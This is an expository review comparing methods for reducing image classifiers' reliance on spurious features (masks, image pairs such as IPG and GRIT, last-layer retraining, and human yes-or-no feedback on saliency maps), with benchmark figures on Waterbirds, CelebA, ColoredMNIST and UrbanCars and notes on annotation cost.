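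Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, tested masks with training sets of 10 to 1,000 images. Each mask marks a small region that is enough to determine the label, such as the beak when two bird species otherwise look identical. Training alternates between an ordinary update on the labels and an update that adjusts an extra layer so that the features of the whole image resemble those of the marked region alone.

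In one task, Tao and Shokri trained networks to distinguish schematic foxes, which have triangular heads, from cats, which have round ones. They then tested them on plain triangles and circles to see whether the networks had learned to use head shape. With labels alone, average accuracy over 30 networks was 58.7% for 50 training images and 84.6% for 1,000. With a mask for every image, it was 77.2% and 91.6%. With 100 masked images, accuracy was 81.3%, nearly as high as with 1,000 images and labels alone.

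In these runs the number of masks grows with the number of labels, so they do not show how many masks a training set of fixed size needs. Tao and Shokri partly address this question with unbalanced training sets in which nine tenths of the images belong to one class. In some runs they supplied masks only for the rare class, which meant five masks in a set of 50 images. They report that even these few masks significantly improved performance on their standard test sets.

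On the tests with new shapes, the benefit of five masks was small. Five masks raised accuracy on triangles and circles from 56.1% to 58.0%, and masks for all 50 images raised it to 61.8%. In a second task, networks trained to tell whether a triangle points up or down had to do the same for pentagons. Five masks raised accuracy from 57.3% to 61.8%, and 50 masks raised it to 79.9%. Ten masks gave a larger share of the full gain in a set of 100 images of foxes and cats, where accuracy was 57.3% with no masks, 64.2% with ten and 65.7% with all 100. The class that has masks also differs in these comparisons, so the number of masks may not be the only cause of the differences.

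The number of masks needed also depends on the training method. Tao and Shokri applied the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues to the same tasks, and it beat training on labels alone in only five of the 14 comparisons on new shapes. After training on 100 balanced triangle images, a network scored 60.5% on pentagons with this penalty, 67.3% with labels alone, and 85.5% with Tao and Shokri's own method.

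Tao and Shokri estimate that masks reduce the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of at least three, and by as much as ten for very small training sets. They quote prices of 1.2 cents for a label and 3.6 cents for a bounding box, which takes about as much work as one of their masks. At these prices, labelling and masking an image would cost 4.8 cents, four times as much as labelling it alone. A tenfold reduction would then save money, but a threefold reduction would not, unless the images themselves were expensive or hard to obtain, as they may be for a rare disease, where the number of patients limits the size of the dataset.

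### Coverage and count

A large collection of pairs can be inadequate if it leaves out some of the variation that the classifier should ignore. Bai and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation for NCM in which they chose the number of spurious features. Each example has 100 features, 20 of which are spurious, and a random rotation mixes the features before the classifier receives them. Twenty perfect pairs were enough for NCM to match the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on data from the test setting.

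NCM can remove only directions that are linear combinations of the pairs' difference vectors, so 19 pairs always leave at least one spurious direction in place. Twenty pairs are enough only if no difference vector is a linear combination of the others. For example, 20 copies of the same pair would provide only one direction.

Bai and colleagues repeated the simulation with pair noise at levels of 0, 1, 5 and 10. Accuracy was as high at level 1 as at level 0, but it fell at levels 5 and 10. They also fixed the number of pairs at 100 and varied r, the number of directions that NCM removes. With little noise, the best r was about 20. With more noise, a slightly larger r worked better, because the estimated directions missed some of the spurious variation.

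The simulation does not show how many pairs a real task needs, because it required 20 pairs only as a result of the researchers' choice to include 20 spurious features. With real features, even a single spurious feature can require many more pairs. Bai and colleagues tried NCM on ColoredMNIST with 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 pairs, using fixed features from CLIP. With 32 pairs, the classifier's accuracy on data like the training data was above the 75% limit for a classifier that ignores colour, so it must still have been using colour. Accuracy on the test data was much higher with 128 or 256 pairs. Recolouring probably changes the features of different digits in somewhat different ways, so a few pairs do not capture the full effect of colour.

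In the GRIT experiments on UrbanCars, Bai and colleagues always used 256 pairs but varied how many changed the background and how many changed the object. Every collection in a comparison used the same 256 original images, so only the kind of partner differed. They repeated the comparison with three separate sets of originals and trained ten classifiers on each collection. The table gives GRIT's mean accuracy in per cent. A feature is "unusual" when it does not match the label as it usually does in training.

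| Background pairs | Object pairs | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (ordinary training) | 45.4 | 76.0 | 28.5 | 20.4 |
| 256 | 0 | 88.5 | 68.4 | 60.3 | 56.7 |
| 128 | 128 | 79.1 | 85.1 | 74.8 | 71.9 |
| 114 | 142 | 78.2 | 85.2 | 74.6 | 71.7 |
| 54 | 202 | 73.7 | 87.5 | 70.4 | 67.9 |
| 0 | 256 | 53.9 | 94.1 | 45.5 | 43.8 |

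With GRIT, replacing half of the 256 background pairs with object pairs raised worst-group accuracy by 15.2 points, from 56.7% to 71.9%. Bai and colleagues also tried 2,048 pairs of each kind, sixteen times as many in total, which raised accuracy by a further 5.5 points, to 77.4%. Prediction consistency also did best with the even mix, reaching 68.3%, compared with 52.9% with background pairs alone and 42.6% with object pairs alone.

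Pairs of one kind can make the other problem worse. An ordinarily trained classifier with the same optimiser settings as GRIT correctly classified 82.5% of the cars for which only the object was unusual, but GRIT with 256 background pairs correctly classified only 68.4%. Once the background was less useful, the classifier apparently relied more on the object, which is the failure that Li and colleagues designed UrbanCars to expose. More background pairs would not have trained it to ignore the object. In an artificial digit task with two colour cues, training with 256 pairs that all changed the same cue left accuracy at 0.02% when both cues were misleading.

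Object pairs produce smaller feature differences than background pairs, so Bai and colleagues included the collection with 202 object pairs to make the total squared difference from each kind about equal. This improved accuracy when only the object was unusual but reduced worst-group accuracy to 67.9%. The advantage of mixing also depends on how the settings were chosen. The table uses the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. When Bai and colleagues instead chose settings by weighting the validation groups by their frequency in training, the even mix reached only 51.7%, compared with 49.3% for background pairs alone.

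## Benchmark comparisons and the other labels they use

The experiments that varied the number of pairs compared IPG mainly with ordinary training. To judge whether pairs are a good use of an annotator's time, we also need to know how well other methods perform and what information they require. Surner and colleagues compared IPG with other methods on three datasets, taking the other methods' results from their original publications.

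### IPG against its rivals

On Waterbirds-100, IPG reached 86.3% worst-group accuracy with 124 pairs. The language-guided attention method of Petryk and colleagues reached 56.7%, and the best of three penalties that use bounding boxes reached 56.1%. When the task was to name the background, IPG reached 86.7% and language guidance 72.9%. The other methods use less information, though. A phrase or a box indicates where the bird is, but the network never trains on a picture of a waterbird on land. IPG's pairs include pasted pictures of waterbirds on land, so part of its 30-point lead may come from the pictures rather than from the way IPG uses them.

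Good methods score close together on ColoredMNIST, where a classifier that ignores colour can reach at most 75%. IPG scored 72.8%, while a network trained on grey images and a competing method that recolours the training images both scored 73.1%. In a version of the dataset without wrong class labels, where the limit is 100%, IPG scored 97.5%. NCM scored 69.3% on the standard version, which Surner and colleagues attribute to the method removing colour only linearly. But NCM used fixed CLIP features while IPG trained a whole network, so the features could also explain the difference.

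On CelebA, several methods that use no pairs do better than IPG. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Information used in training besides class labels | Worst group | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 47.8 | 94.9 |
| Learning from Failure | none | 70.6 | 86.0 |
| IPG | 1,208 pairs | 74.7 | 90.8 |
| Just Train Twice | none | 81.1 | 88.0 |
| EvA-E | none | 82.7 | 88.7 |
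| GroupDRO | group labels | 88.9 | 92.9 |
| DKT | group labels | 92.3 | 94.6 |

Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network normally, then trains a second network with extra weight on the training images that the first one misclassified. Its worst-group accuracy is 6.4 points higher than IPG's. IPG's mean has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. GroupDRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, puts more weight on groups with a high loss and needs a group label for every training image. Surner and colleagues describe IPG as conservative because it keeps a higher overall accuracy than JTT, but GroupDRO beats IPG on both overall and worst-group accuracy.

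JTT can work on CelebA because the training set contains some blond men, many of whom an ordinary network misclassifies. Waterbirds-100 has no such exceptions. The case for pairs is therefore strongest when the training data contain no exceptions and someone can make accurate pairs. Accurate pairs are harder to make with portraits than with birds pasted onto backgrounds.

### The labels behind the settings

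Surner and colleagues chose IPG's settings, including the step size α, the threshold τ, the margin m and the learning rate, with an automated search of 100 trials per dataset. For Waterbirds-100 and CelebA, the search maximised worst-group accuracy on the official validation images, which requires a group label for each image. For ColoredMNIST, it used a slice of the test environment, where colour usually contradicts the label. Surner and colleagues kept this slice separate from the final test images, but the search still used labelled examples in which the shortcut fails.

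If the validation data had resembled the training data, a search for the highest validation accuracy could have favoured settings that let the classifier rely on colour. On an even mix of the two ColoredMNIST training environments, a classifier that uses only colour scores about 85%, above the 75% limit for one that ignores colour.

A poor choice of the threshold τ can greatly reduce accuracy. With α = 0.1, accuracy on ColoredMNIST was 68.9% at τ = 0.1, 33.2% at τ = 0.5 and 15.3% at τ = 0.9, the last slightly below the accuracy of ordinary training. At τ = 0.9, IPG's strict rule applies only while at least 90% of the pairs in a batch disagree. Even at τ = 0.1, the standard deviation over ten runs was 9.0 points, compared with 0.5 in the main experiment, where τ was 0.

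Worst-group accuracy was less sensitive to α and τ on the other datasets. Across nine combinations, it ranged from 78.0% to 81.0% on Waterbirds-100 and from 68.4% to 74.5% on CelebA. All nine Waterbirds-100 results were at least five points below the 86.3% of the main experiment, which again used τ = 0. Surner and colleagues argue that a relaxed threshold helps on CelebA, where their chosen setting gave 74.7% and τ = 0 gave 70.9%. This difference of 3.8 points is weak evidence, since its standard error is about 4.

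For new datasets, Surner and colleagues recommend starting with α = 0.1 and τ = 0, the values the search found for Waterbirds-100. Someone without group-labelled validation images could follow this advice but would still have to choose a learning rate and a margin. The margins in the main experiments ranged from 0.08 to 1.5. They report no results with settings chosen without examples that break the correlation, so it is unclear how well IPG would perform when tuned that way.

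Surner and colleagues also used group labels to make the CelebA pairs. They sampled 1,300 source portraits from each of the four groups, including nearly all the blond men, and adapted the editing instruction to the group. Blond men thus made up a quarter of the source portraits, even though they make up less than 1% of the training set.

Methods that compete with IPG often have the same advantage. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, point out that JTT and similar methods train without group labels but use them on validation data to choose their settings. GRIT's experiments also use group labels this way. Their version of Waterbirds has 240 pairs and 1,199 group-labelled validation images. In UrbanCars, both spurious features are misleading for 250 cars in the validation set but only 20 in the much larger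 training set.

### Using the validation labels for training

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with group-labelled data should use it to improve the model instead of only tuning it. Their method, deep feature reweighting, trains a network in the ordinary way, then replaces its last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on a small set with equal-sized groups. The method relies on the network already recognising birds, even if its last layer gives the background too much weight. In one experiment, a network trained on Waterbirds without any exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it reached 94%.

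Kirichenko and colleagues reached 92.9% on standard Waterbirds by fitting a new last layer on about 500 validation images. On CelebA their method reached 88.3%, 13.6 points above IPG and close to GroupDRO. Standard Waterbirds is easier than Waterbirds-100 because its training set includes 240 exceptions. Kirichenko and colleagues also ran a version closer to Waterbirds-100, removing the exceptions when training the network and using them only to fit the last layer. This gave 89.9% on Waterbirds and 89.0% on CelebA. Each last-layer fit on Waterbirds used 224 images, 56 from each of the four groups, because the smallest group has only 56. IPG reached 86.3% with 124 pairs, or 248 images.

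For another baseline, they took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained all its layers on the group-balanced validation images instead of the training set. It reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. The validation labels, which IPG used only to choose settings, could therefore have been used to train a strong classifier without any pairs.

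This does not make pairs redundant. Searching over 100 settings extracts much less information from validation images than training on them does, so IPG might need far fewer of them. Retraining the last layer also requires real examples that break the correlation, whereas an annotator can make a pair by pasting a bird onto a new background.

Retraining also depends on the features that the earlier layers have already learned. Without ImageNet pretraining, it reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds. On a five-class digit task in which colour perfectly predicted the label, it raised a small network's worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%, compared with 94.5% when the network was trained on data without this correlation. IPG could in principle do better in such cases because it also trains the earlier layers, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same task.

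Later work confirms that the benefit comes mainly from the balance of the data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated reports that retraining helps even when the held-out images are as unbalanced as the training set. They kept the total amount of data fixed and varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of that of the majority groups, separately for each stage of training. Retraining gave a clear gain over ordinary training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. On four standard datasets without rebalancing, retraining was either worse than ordinary training on all the data or within one standard deviation of it.

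Hill and colleagues explain in the same way why some variants succeed without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting, for instance, weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the first network assigned to the correct class, and also adjusts for class size. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of one with p = 0.9. Examples that break the correlation tend to have a low p, so the weights partly balance the groups, but only if the held-out data include such examples.

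### GRIT with eight training objectives

Because GRIT removes directions from the features before training, Bai and colleagues could combine it with eight training objectives. Besides ordinary training, these are:

- spectral decoupling (SD), which penalises large class scores;
- RDM, which makes the distribution of losses in the worst environment resemble the overall distribution;
- IRM, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, which seeks one classifier that is optimal in every environment;
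- V-REx, which penalises differences in average loss between environments;
- Fishr, which matches the variance of the gradients between environments;
- GroupDRO;
- LISA, which trains on mixtures of examples chosen to weaken the link between the label and the environment.

The experiments compared each objective alone, with a prediction consistency penalty (PC), and with GRIT. PC and GRIT used the same pairs, 256 for ColoredMNIST and 240 for Waterbirds. Every classifier was linear and used frozen CLIP features. The table gives mean test accuracy for ColoredMNIST and worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, in per cent over ten runs.

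| Objective | ColoredMNIST, alone | + PC | + GRIT | Waterbirds, alone | + PC | + GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.0 | 57.2 | 67.9 | 52.7 | 66.8 | 70.1 |
| SD | 17.0 | 56.7 | 67.8 | 52.1 | 66.8 | 70.1 |
| RDM | 40.0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 52.8 | 78.6 | 76.3 |
| IRM | 59.9 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 47.8 | 77.9 | 78.8 |
| V-REx | 54.8 | 60.0 | 68.2 | 48.3 | 78.1 | 81.0 |
| Fishr | 65.3 | 65.3 | 68.9 | 47.2 | 76.7 | 80.8 |
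| GroupDRO | 30.9 | 61.5 | 68.0 | 79.8 | 81.7 | 81.9 |
| LISA | 36.7 | 61.6 | 67.8 | 79.7 | 80.8 | 82.3 |

GRIT improved every objective and beat PC in 15 of the 16 comparisons, although its lead over PC with GroupDRO on Waterbirds is within chance variation. On ColoredMNIST, the choice of objective made little difference once GRIT had removed the colour directions, since all eight results fall between 67.6% and 70.3%. On Waterbirds, other labels still made a large difference. GroupDRO, which uses a group label for every training image, reached 79.8% without pairs, almost ten points more than ordinary training with GRIT. Adding GRIT to GroupDRO gained only another 2.1 points.

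GroupDRO did badly on ColoredMNIST because Bai and colleagues defined its groups by label and training environment, not by colour. The objectives used different kinds of information, so the fairest comparisons are within a row of the table. The figures are not comparable with IPG's, because IPG trained whole networks and its Waterbirds-100 training set had no exceptions to the correlation between bird type and background.

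### New pictures or the comparison between them

A pair supplies a new picture and the information that this picture should get the same answer as another one. Separating the two contributions requires a control trained on the same pictures, treated as ordinary labelled examples, but Surner and colleagues report none. IPG uses the pictures only in its corrective loss, so its gain does not come from treating them as ordinary examples. However, ordinary training on them might have achieved much of the same gain with fewer resources.

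Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way on Waterbirds with and without its 240 exceptions, and their results suggest how much labelled pictures alone can help. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with the exceptions and 38.4% without them, a difference of 35 points. IPG's 124 pairs contain 124 pictures of birds on the "wrong" background and raised accuracy by 48 points. Half as many exceptions would probably help less, and ordinary training on Waterbirds is sensitive to its settings, with results ranging from 24.1% to 76.5% in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests. Still, a substantial part of IPG's gain could come from the labelled pictures alone, which the missing control would have tested.

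GRIT's Waterbirds experiment includes a useful control. Bai and colleagues removed the 240 original exceptions from the training set and replaced them with 240 new composites, each showing a bird from another training image on the opposite background. All the methods therefore trained on both members of every pair as ordinary labelled examples. Ordinary training on this set reached 52.7%, PC 66.8% and GRIT 70.1%. Because the labelled pictures were identical, GRIT's gain of 17.4 points over ordinary training must come from knowing which pictures were paired.

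On ColoredMNIST, GRIT used the pair images only to find the directions to remove, not as labelled training data, so its 50.9-point gain did not come from extra labelled examples. However, the experiment did not include a comparison with adding the recoloured digits as ordinary training data, and recolouring can itself be very effective on this dataset.

*Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* includes the control for five image datasets. ImageNet-9 and NICO test object recognition in new surroundings, PACS tests it in new artistic styles, iWildCam uses wildlife photographs from new locations, and Camelyon tests tumour detection in tissue from a new hospital. Gao and colleagues edited training images to suit each dataset, for example by pasting animals into scenes from other locations or changing the colour of the tissue stain. They then trained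 models with the edited images as extra data, either alone or with a penalty for treating an image and its edited version differently.

The table gives means over three runs. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for iWildCam, where a score that combines missed animals and false detections is calculated for each species and then averaged. The last four columns differ in what the penalty compares.

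| Dataset | Ordinary training | Edited images as extra data | Probabilities, all classes | Logits, all classes | Logit of the pair's class | Contributions to that logit (LAM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 83.3 | 86.0 | 86.9 | 86.8 | 86.2 | 88.1 |
| NICO | 95.3 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.9 | 96.5 |
| PACS | 82.8 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 83.1 | 85.3 | 86.0 |
| iWildCam | 30.2 | 36.5 | 40.3 | 34.3 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
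| Camelyon | 65.2 | 90.5 | 92.8 | 93.4 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Average | 71.4 | 78.7 | 80.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 81.1 |

LAM raised average accuracy by 9.7 points over ordinary training, and the edited images alone account for 7.3 of those points. Most of that comes from Camelyon, where changing the stain colour improved accuracy by 25 points. Across the other four datasets, the edited images account for about 56% of the gain and the comparison for the rest. On ImageNet-9, LAM with edited versions of 5% of the training images scored 88.1%, slightly more than the 87.8% from adding edited versions of all the images as ordinary training data. The comparison may therefore greatly reduce the number of edited images needed, which would help when they are hard to produce.

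These experiments also depended less on special validation data. For ImageNet-9, NICO and PACS, Gao and colleagues used held-out images from the training domains to choose the penalty weight, and LAM still beat plain extra data by 0.6 to 2.1 points. For iWildCam and Camelyon, they used images from locations or hospitals outside the training data.

### Comparing contributions or predictions

The last two columns of the same table give the closest comparison between aligning a model's reasons and aligning its predictions, since both penalties concern only the pair's class. Comparing contributions was better on four of the five datasets, and by 1.1 points on average. With generic random edits such as rotations and colour changes, it was better on all five, by 1.4 points on average.

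Restricting the penalty to one class mattered about as much. Matching only the logit of the pair's class averaged 80.0%, against 78.6% for matching the logits of all classes. This is relevant to IPG, which compares the contributions to all classes. Gao and colleagues did not test that version, and Surner and colleagues did not compare it with aligning predictions.

Camelyon, the only dataset here with two classes, gives less support to LAM. With the stain edits, LAM scored 93.5%, and another probability-matching method, which is not in the table, scored 94.8%. The standard deviations were 1.8 and 1.2 points over three runs, so it is uncertain which method is better. With generic edits, LAM had the highest mean on this dataset. Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars are also two-class tasks, so an advantage on wildlife photographs with many species may not carry over to them.

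GRIT's comparison with PC does not settle the matter, because GRIT does not use a penalty to align either contributions or predictions. Its advantage is evidence for removing directions rather than discouraging the classifier from using them.

### Why a simple penalty failed in one experiment and worked in another

Surner and colleagues tested a simpler version of IPG that combines the classification and alignment losses without the gradient scaling. It reached 10.2% on ColoredMNIST and 33.1% on Waterbirds-100, both lower than with ordinary training. Colour matches the label in 10% of the ColoredMNIST test images, so the network was apparently relying almost completely on colour. On CelebA, however, it reached 72.2%, close to IPG's 74.7%. In GRIT's experiments, a simple penalty on prediction differences raised ColoredMNIST accuracy from 17.0% to 57.2%.

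The two penalties also differed in how they were weighted and what kind of model they were applied to. Bai and colleagues tried four strengths from 0.01 to 10 and chose among them on validation data, which included a colour environment absent from training. Surner and colleagues mention no adjustable weight on the alignment loss in their simple version. Bai and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on CLIP features, whereas the ColoredMNIST network in the IPG experiment had to learn its features with the penalty applied.

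A simple penalty can work when the whole network is trained, since Gao and colleagues did this with LAM and tuned its weight. An unsuitable weight is therefore a likely cause of the 10.2%. The weight matters especially on ColoredMNIST, because colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does, and the network has to accept a higher classification loss to ignore colour. The ablation shows that the balance between the two gradients is important, but not that a well-tuned sum of losses would fail. Testing that would require repeating the experiment with a range of weights.

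Tuning depends on the validation data. On UrbanCars with the even mix of pairs, PC's worst-group accuracy fell from 68.3% to 29.9% when Bai and colleagues weighted the validation groups by their frequency in training. Across all the pair collections, tuning with that weighting selected the weakest available penalty in 12 of 15 cases.

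## Image studies with feedback from people

The pairs in the IPG and GRIT experiments came from programs and image editors, so the results show only what a classifier can gain from such pairs. Studies that ask people for judgements are needed to show how long annotators take, how often they disagree, and whether their answers are good enough to train on. Several well-known comparisons of methods instead take masks or boxes from an existing dataset, which simulates an annotator who answers instantly and as accurately as the dataset allows.

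### Asking whether the model looks in the right place

Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, collected answers from 5,893 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a training image overlaid with a saliency map from an ordinarily trained network. For Waterbirds, the question was "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" Another task used CelebA portraits chosen so that hair colour was correlated with smiling. Workers saw each face with the highlighted regions more visible than the rest, and said whether they could tell if the person was smiling. They didn't need to know that hair colour was the spurious feature.

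Two workers judged each map. Lee and colleagues used the map as a good example if both said yes and as a bad example if both said no. If the two disagreed, the map had no influence on the model's attention. This design requires about 59,000 answers across three datasets. Lee and colleagues do not report the time per answer or how often the workers disagreed.

Training uses each verdict together with the map it refers to. Let M be the original map and M′ the network's map during training, both scaled to a maximum of 1. After two yes answers, the penalty is the sum of M′(1 − M) over the map, which discourages attention to places that are dark in the approved map. After two no answers, it is the sum of M′M, which discourages attention to places highlighted in the rejected map. A rejected map does not show where the bird is, so the network could reduce this penalty by moving its attention from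 the water to the sky.

The yes answers were more useful than the no answers. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.3% with both penalties, 67.4% with only the penalty for approved maps, and 46.6% with only the penalty for rejected maps. This could limit the method on data such as Waterbirds-100, where a network might focus on the background in nearly every image, so its maps would get few yes answers.

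The table gives results in per cent, averaged over five runs except for the original network. The first two columns of figures show worst-group accuracy, and the last shows accuracy on ImageNet-9 pictures with shuffled backgrounds.

| Method | Source of the judgements | Waterbirds | Smiling | ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | none | 28.4 | 32.6 | 78.3 |
| More ordinary training | none | 22.5 | 37.8 | 77.9 |
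| Verdicts on saliency maps | workers | 72.3 | 83.3 | 80.9 |
| Verdicts on internal features | workers | 69.0 | 69.5 | 78.6 |
| Both kinds of verdict | workers | 76.0 | 84.4 | 81.7 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | masks from the dataset | 54.0 | 42.2 | 80.1 |
| Bounding boxes | boxes from the dataset | 66.4 | 33.3 | 80.8 |

CelebA has no masks for smiles, so Lee and colleagues generated regions covering the eyes and mouth and drew boxes around them. The boxes also include the nose and cheeks, where hair often falls, and a box that contains the spurious feature cannot discourage its use. On ImageNet-9, boxes and verdicts on maps did equally well. These results therefore do not show that a click is more useful than a mask.

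Lee and colleagues reused the maps and verdicts they had collected for the original network to train five networks of a newer design, ConvNeXt. Average worst-group accuracy rose from 66.2% to 76.7% on Waterbirds and from 26.8% to 49.5% on the smiling task. Annotators need not start again whenever the network changes, because a saved map with a verdict works like a rough mask.

### Judging features instead of images

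Judging internal features takes fewer answers because each judgement applies to the whole dataset. For every feature in the last layer before the classifier, Lee and colleagues found the three image patches that activated it most and asked whether each patch lay on the bird. They deleted the features whose patches were mostly irrelevant, then retrained the last layer. On Waterbirds this took 2,060 answers, one per patch, and removed 1,034 of 2,048 features.

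That is about a fifth of the 9,590 answers used for the full set of saliency verdicts, and accuracy was only 3.3 points lower. But the saliency method also worked with fewer answers. With verdicts on 500 of the 4,795 images, or about 1,000 answers, its worst-group accuracy was 69.7%. (Lee and colleagues report 69.7% as the group average and 83.6% as the worst-group accuracy, but they must have swapped the two, since the worst group's accuracy cannot exceed the average.) Deleting features worked well only when workers had judged nearly all of them. Deletion hardly helped on ImageNet-9, which Lee and colleagues attribute to features that are irrelevant to one class but relevant to another.

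Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Black Sheep in the Herd*, applied the same idea to models that recognise objects using written attributes, such as "wheels" for a mountain bike. The attribute lists also contained items like "trees" and "road". The researchers looked at five images per class, with a heatmap for each attribute, and deleted the attributes they judged to belong to the surroundings rather than the object, on average about 6% of the list. Over four datasets, accuracy on classes absent from training rose from 65.3% to 67.7% with one method and from 66.1% to 67.7% with another.

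The researchers made these judgements themselves and considered the procedure too resource-intensive for large datasets. Their final method uses a multimodal language model to identify which attributes belong to the object. Earlier, they had instructed the language model that generated the list to focus on the object, but this reduced the share of spurious attributes only from 6.1% to 5.8%.

### A few answers spread over many images

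Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *SLIM*, reduced the number of answers further by asking only about typical images. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and weight each image's features by its saliency map. Images in which the network relies on similar things then lie close together.
2. Divide the images into clusters and ask people about the image nearest the centre of each cluster, again with a yes-or-no question about the highlight.
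3. Spread the answers to neighbouring images, so that every image gets an estimated probability that the network's attention is correct.
4. Drop the images with incorrect attention. From the rest, draw a small set in which each kind of object appears in varied surroundings.
5. Train on this set.

On Waterbirds, 120 answers raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.1%, and on CelebA's hair-colour task, 200 answers raised it from 47.7% to 89.4%. Xuan and colleagues asked medical experts instead of online workers for a skin-lesion dataset, where coloured patches stuck to the skin tend to accompany benign lesions. The experts' 120 answers raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 79.1%.

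| Answers, Waterbirds | Worst group | Answers, CelebA | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 78.2 | 100 | 86.4 |
| 90 | 85.9 | 150 | 87.8 |
| 120 | 89.1 | 200 | 89.4 |
| 150 | 89.4 | 250 | 89.4 |
| 180 | 89.3 | 300 | 89.5 |

Accuracy levels off at 120 answers on Waterbirds and 200 on CelebA, or 2.5% and 0.12% of the training images.

On Waterbirds, the size of the final training set mattered almost as much as the number of answers. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1% with 10% of the training images, but 82.4% with 5% and 82.3% with 12%. Someone who can't measure worst-group accuracy could easily miss such a narrow peak. On CelebA, all sizes from 5% to 20% gave about 89%.

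A variant of SLIM selects images from the validation set and retrains only the last layer. It reached 91.0% on Waterbirds with 40 answers and 89.2% with 25, but 78.9% with ten, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. It needs so few answers partly because half the birds of each class in the Waterbirds validation set already appear against the "wrong" background. Kirichenko's and Hill's studies show how much retraining the last layer on balanced images helps on its own. A control that retrained on randomly chosen validation images would show how much the 40 answers add.

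SLIM's results cannot be ranked against those of Lee and colleagues, although both used the same dataset and type of network. Just Train Twice, which needs no annotators, scores 46.9% on Waterbirds in Lee and colleagues' comparison and 83.1% in Xuan and colleagues'. This 36-point difference must come from how the researchers trained and tuned the method.

### Speed and agreement

Xuan and colleagues also measured how people answer, using 120 random images from Waterbirds and 120 from NICO, a set of images of animals in different surroundings. They recruited 60 workers for each task on the platform Prolific. Some workers named the background, which amounts to giving a group label, while others judged where the model's highlight lay. Agreement means the share of workers who gave the most common answer for an image.

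| Dataset | Task | Seconds per answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | name the background | 4.9 ± 2.3 | 81.9% |
| Waterbirds | judge the highlight | 4.5 ± 1.4 | 94.6% |
| NICO | name the background | 7.9 ± 3.8 | 70.1% |
| NICO | judge the highlight | 5.3 ± 1.6 | 95.1% |

At 4.5 seconds each, one person could give the 120 answers for Waterbirds in nine minutes. This is faster than collecting group labels mainly because it requires fewer images, since the two tasks take almost the same time per image on Waterbirds. The lower agreement on backgrounds matters because methods such as GroupDRO depend on these labels, and benchmark datasets supply them without human error. But part of the difference on NICO arises because workers chose among several backgrounds but only two descriptions of the highlight, and more options leave more room to disagree.

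With agreement of about 95%, two randomly chosen workers would give different verdicts on somewhat less than a tenth of the images, so the two-worker rule of Lee and colleagues would discard few maps. But workers can agree and still be wrong, since the same map can mislead all of them.

Timing data for harder corrections are scarce. In *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (2025), 12 participants corrected 20 images each, either with standard tools or with an interface that helps explain the model's errors and applies corrections to other images. Participants reported less repetitive work with the new interface. They were labelling regions within an image, so the effort is not comparable with answering yes or no about a whole image.

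### Clicks left over from labelling

People can also show where an object is without answering an extra question. Han, Choe and colleagues (2023), in *Neglected Free Lunch*, repeated the original labelling of ImageNet, in which workers see a grid of pictures and click on those that show, for example, a French bulldog. They recorded where each click landed. One worker judged each image, and the labelling cost $24,000, or about two cents per image. A project that is already collecting labels would get the click locations at no extra cost.

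The workers selected 1.11 million of the 1.28 million training images. Where ImageNet also has a box around the object, 82.9% of the clicks fell inside it. The workers were only trying to select a picture, so nothing prompted them to aim at the object. For COCO, a dataset of scenes with several objects, workers dragged an icon onto each object they recognised, and 92.3% of the icons landed inside the object's exact outline. The misses in both datasets are real human errors with a known rate.

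Han and colleagues gave the network an extra output that predicts the click's position, and added the prediction error to the classification loss. The idea is that a network that has to locate the dog will rely more on it. The guidance is weak because nothing directly penalises using the background.

The effect was correspondingly small. One measure of reliance on backgrounds is the drop in accuracy when a picture is given a background from a random class instead of its own class. For a standard ResNet-50 network, the clicks reduced this drop from 6.3 to 5.6 points. The drop shrank in all seven networks that Han and colleagues tested, but accuracy on a second background test fell in two of them.

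As a control, Han and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to predict random points instead of the annotators' clicks. This also reduced the drop, to 5.9 points, so the real clicks account for less than half of the improvement. Random points gave nearly all of the benefit in a second comparison and none in a third. They did not vary the error rate of the clicks, so their results show that clicks with about 17% errors can help a little, but not how much better accurate clicks would have been.

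### Accepting or rejecting altered pictures

A saliency map shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not which features of those parts. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that SLIM misses spurious features such as colour and lighting. In ColoredMNIST, for example, the ink colour occupies the same pixels as the digit, so a worker would approve the map of a network that used the colour instead of the shape.

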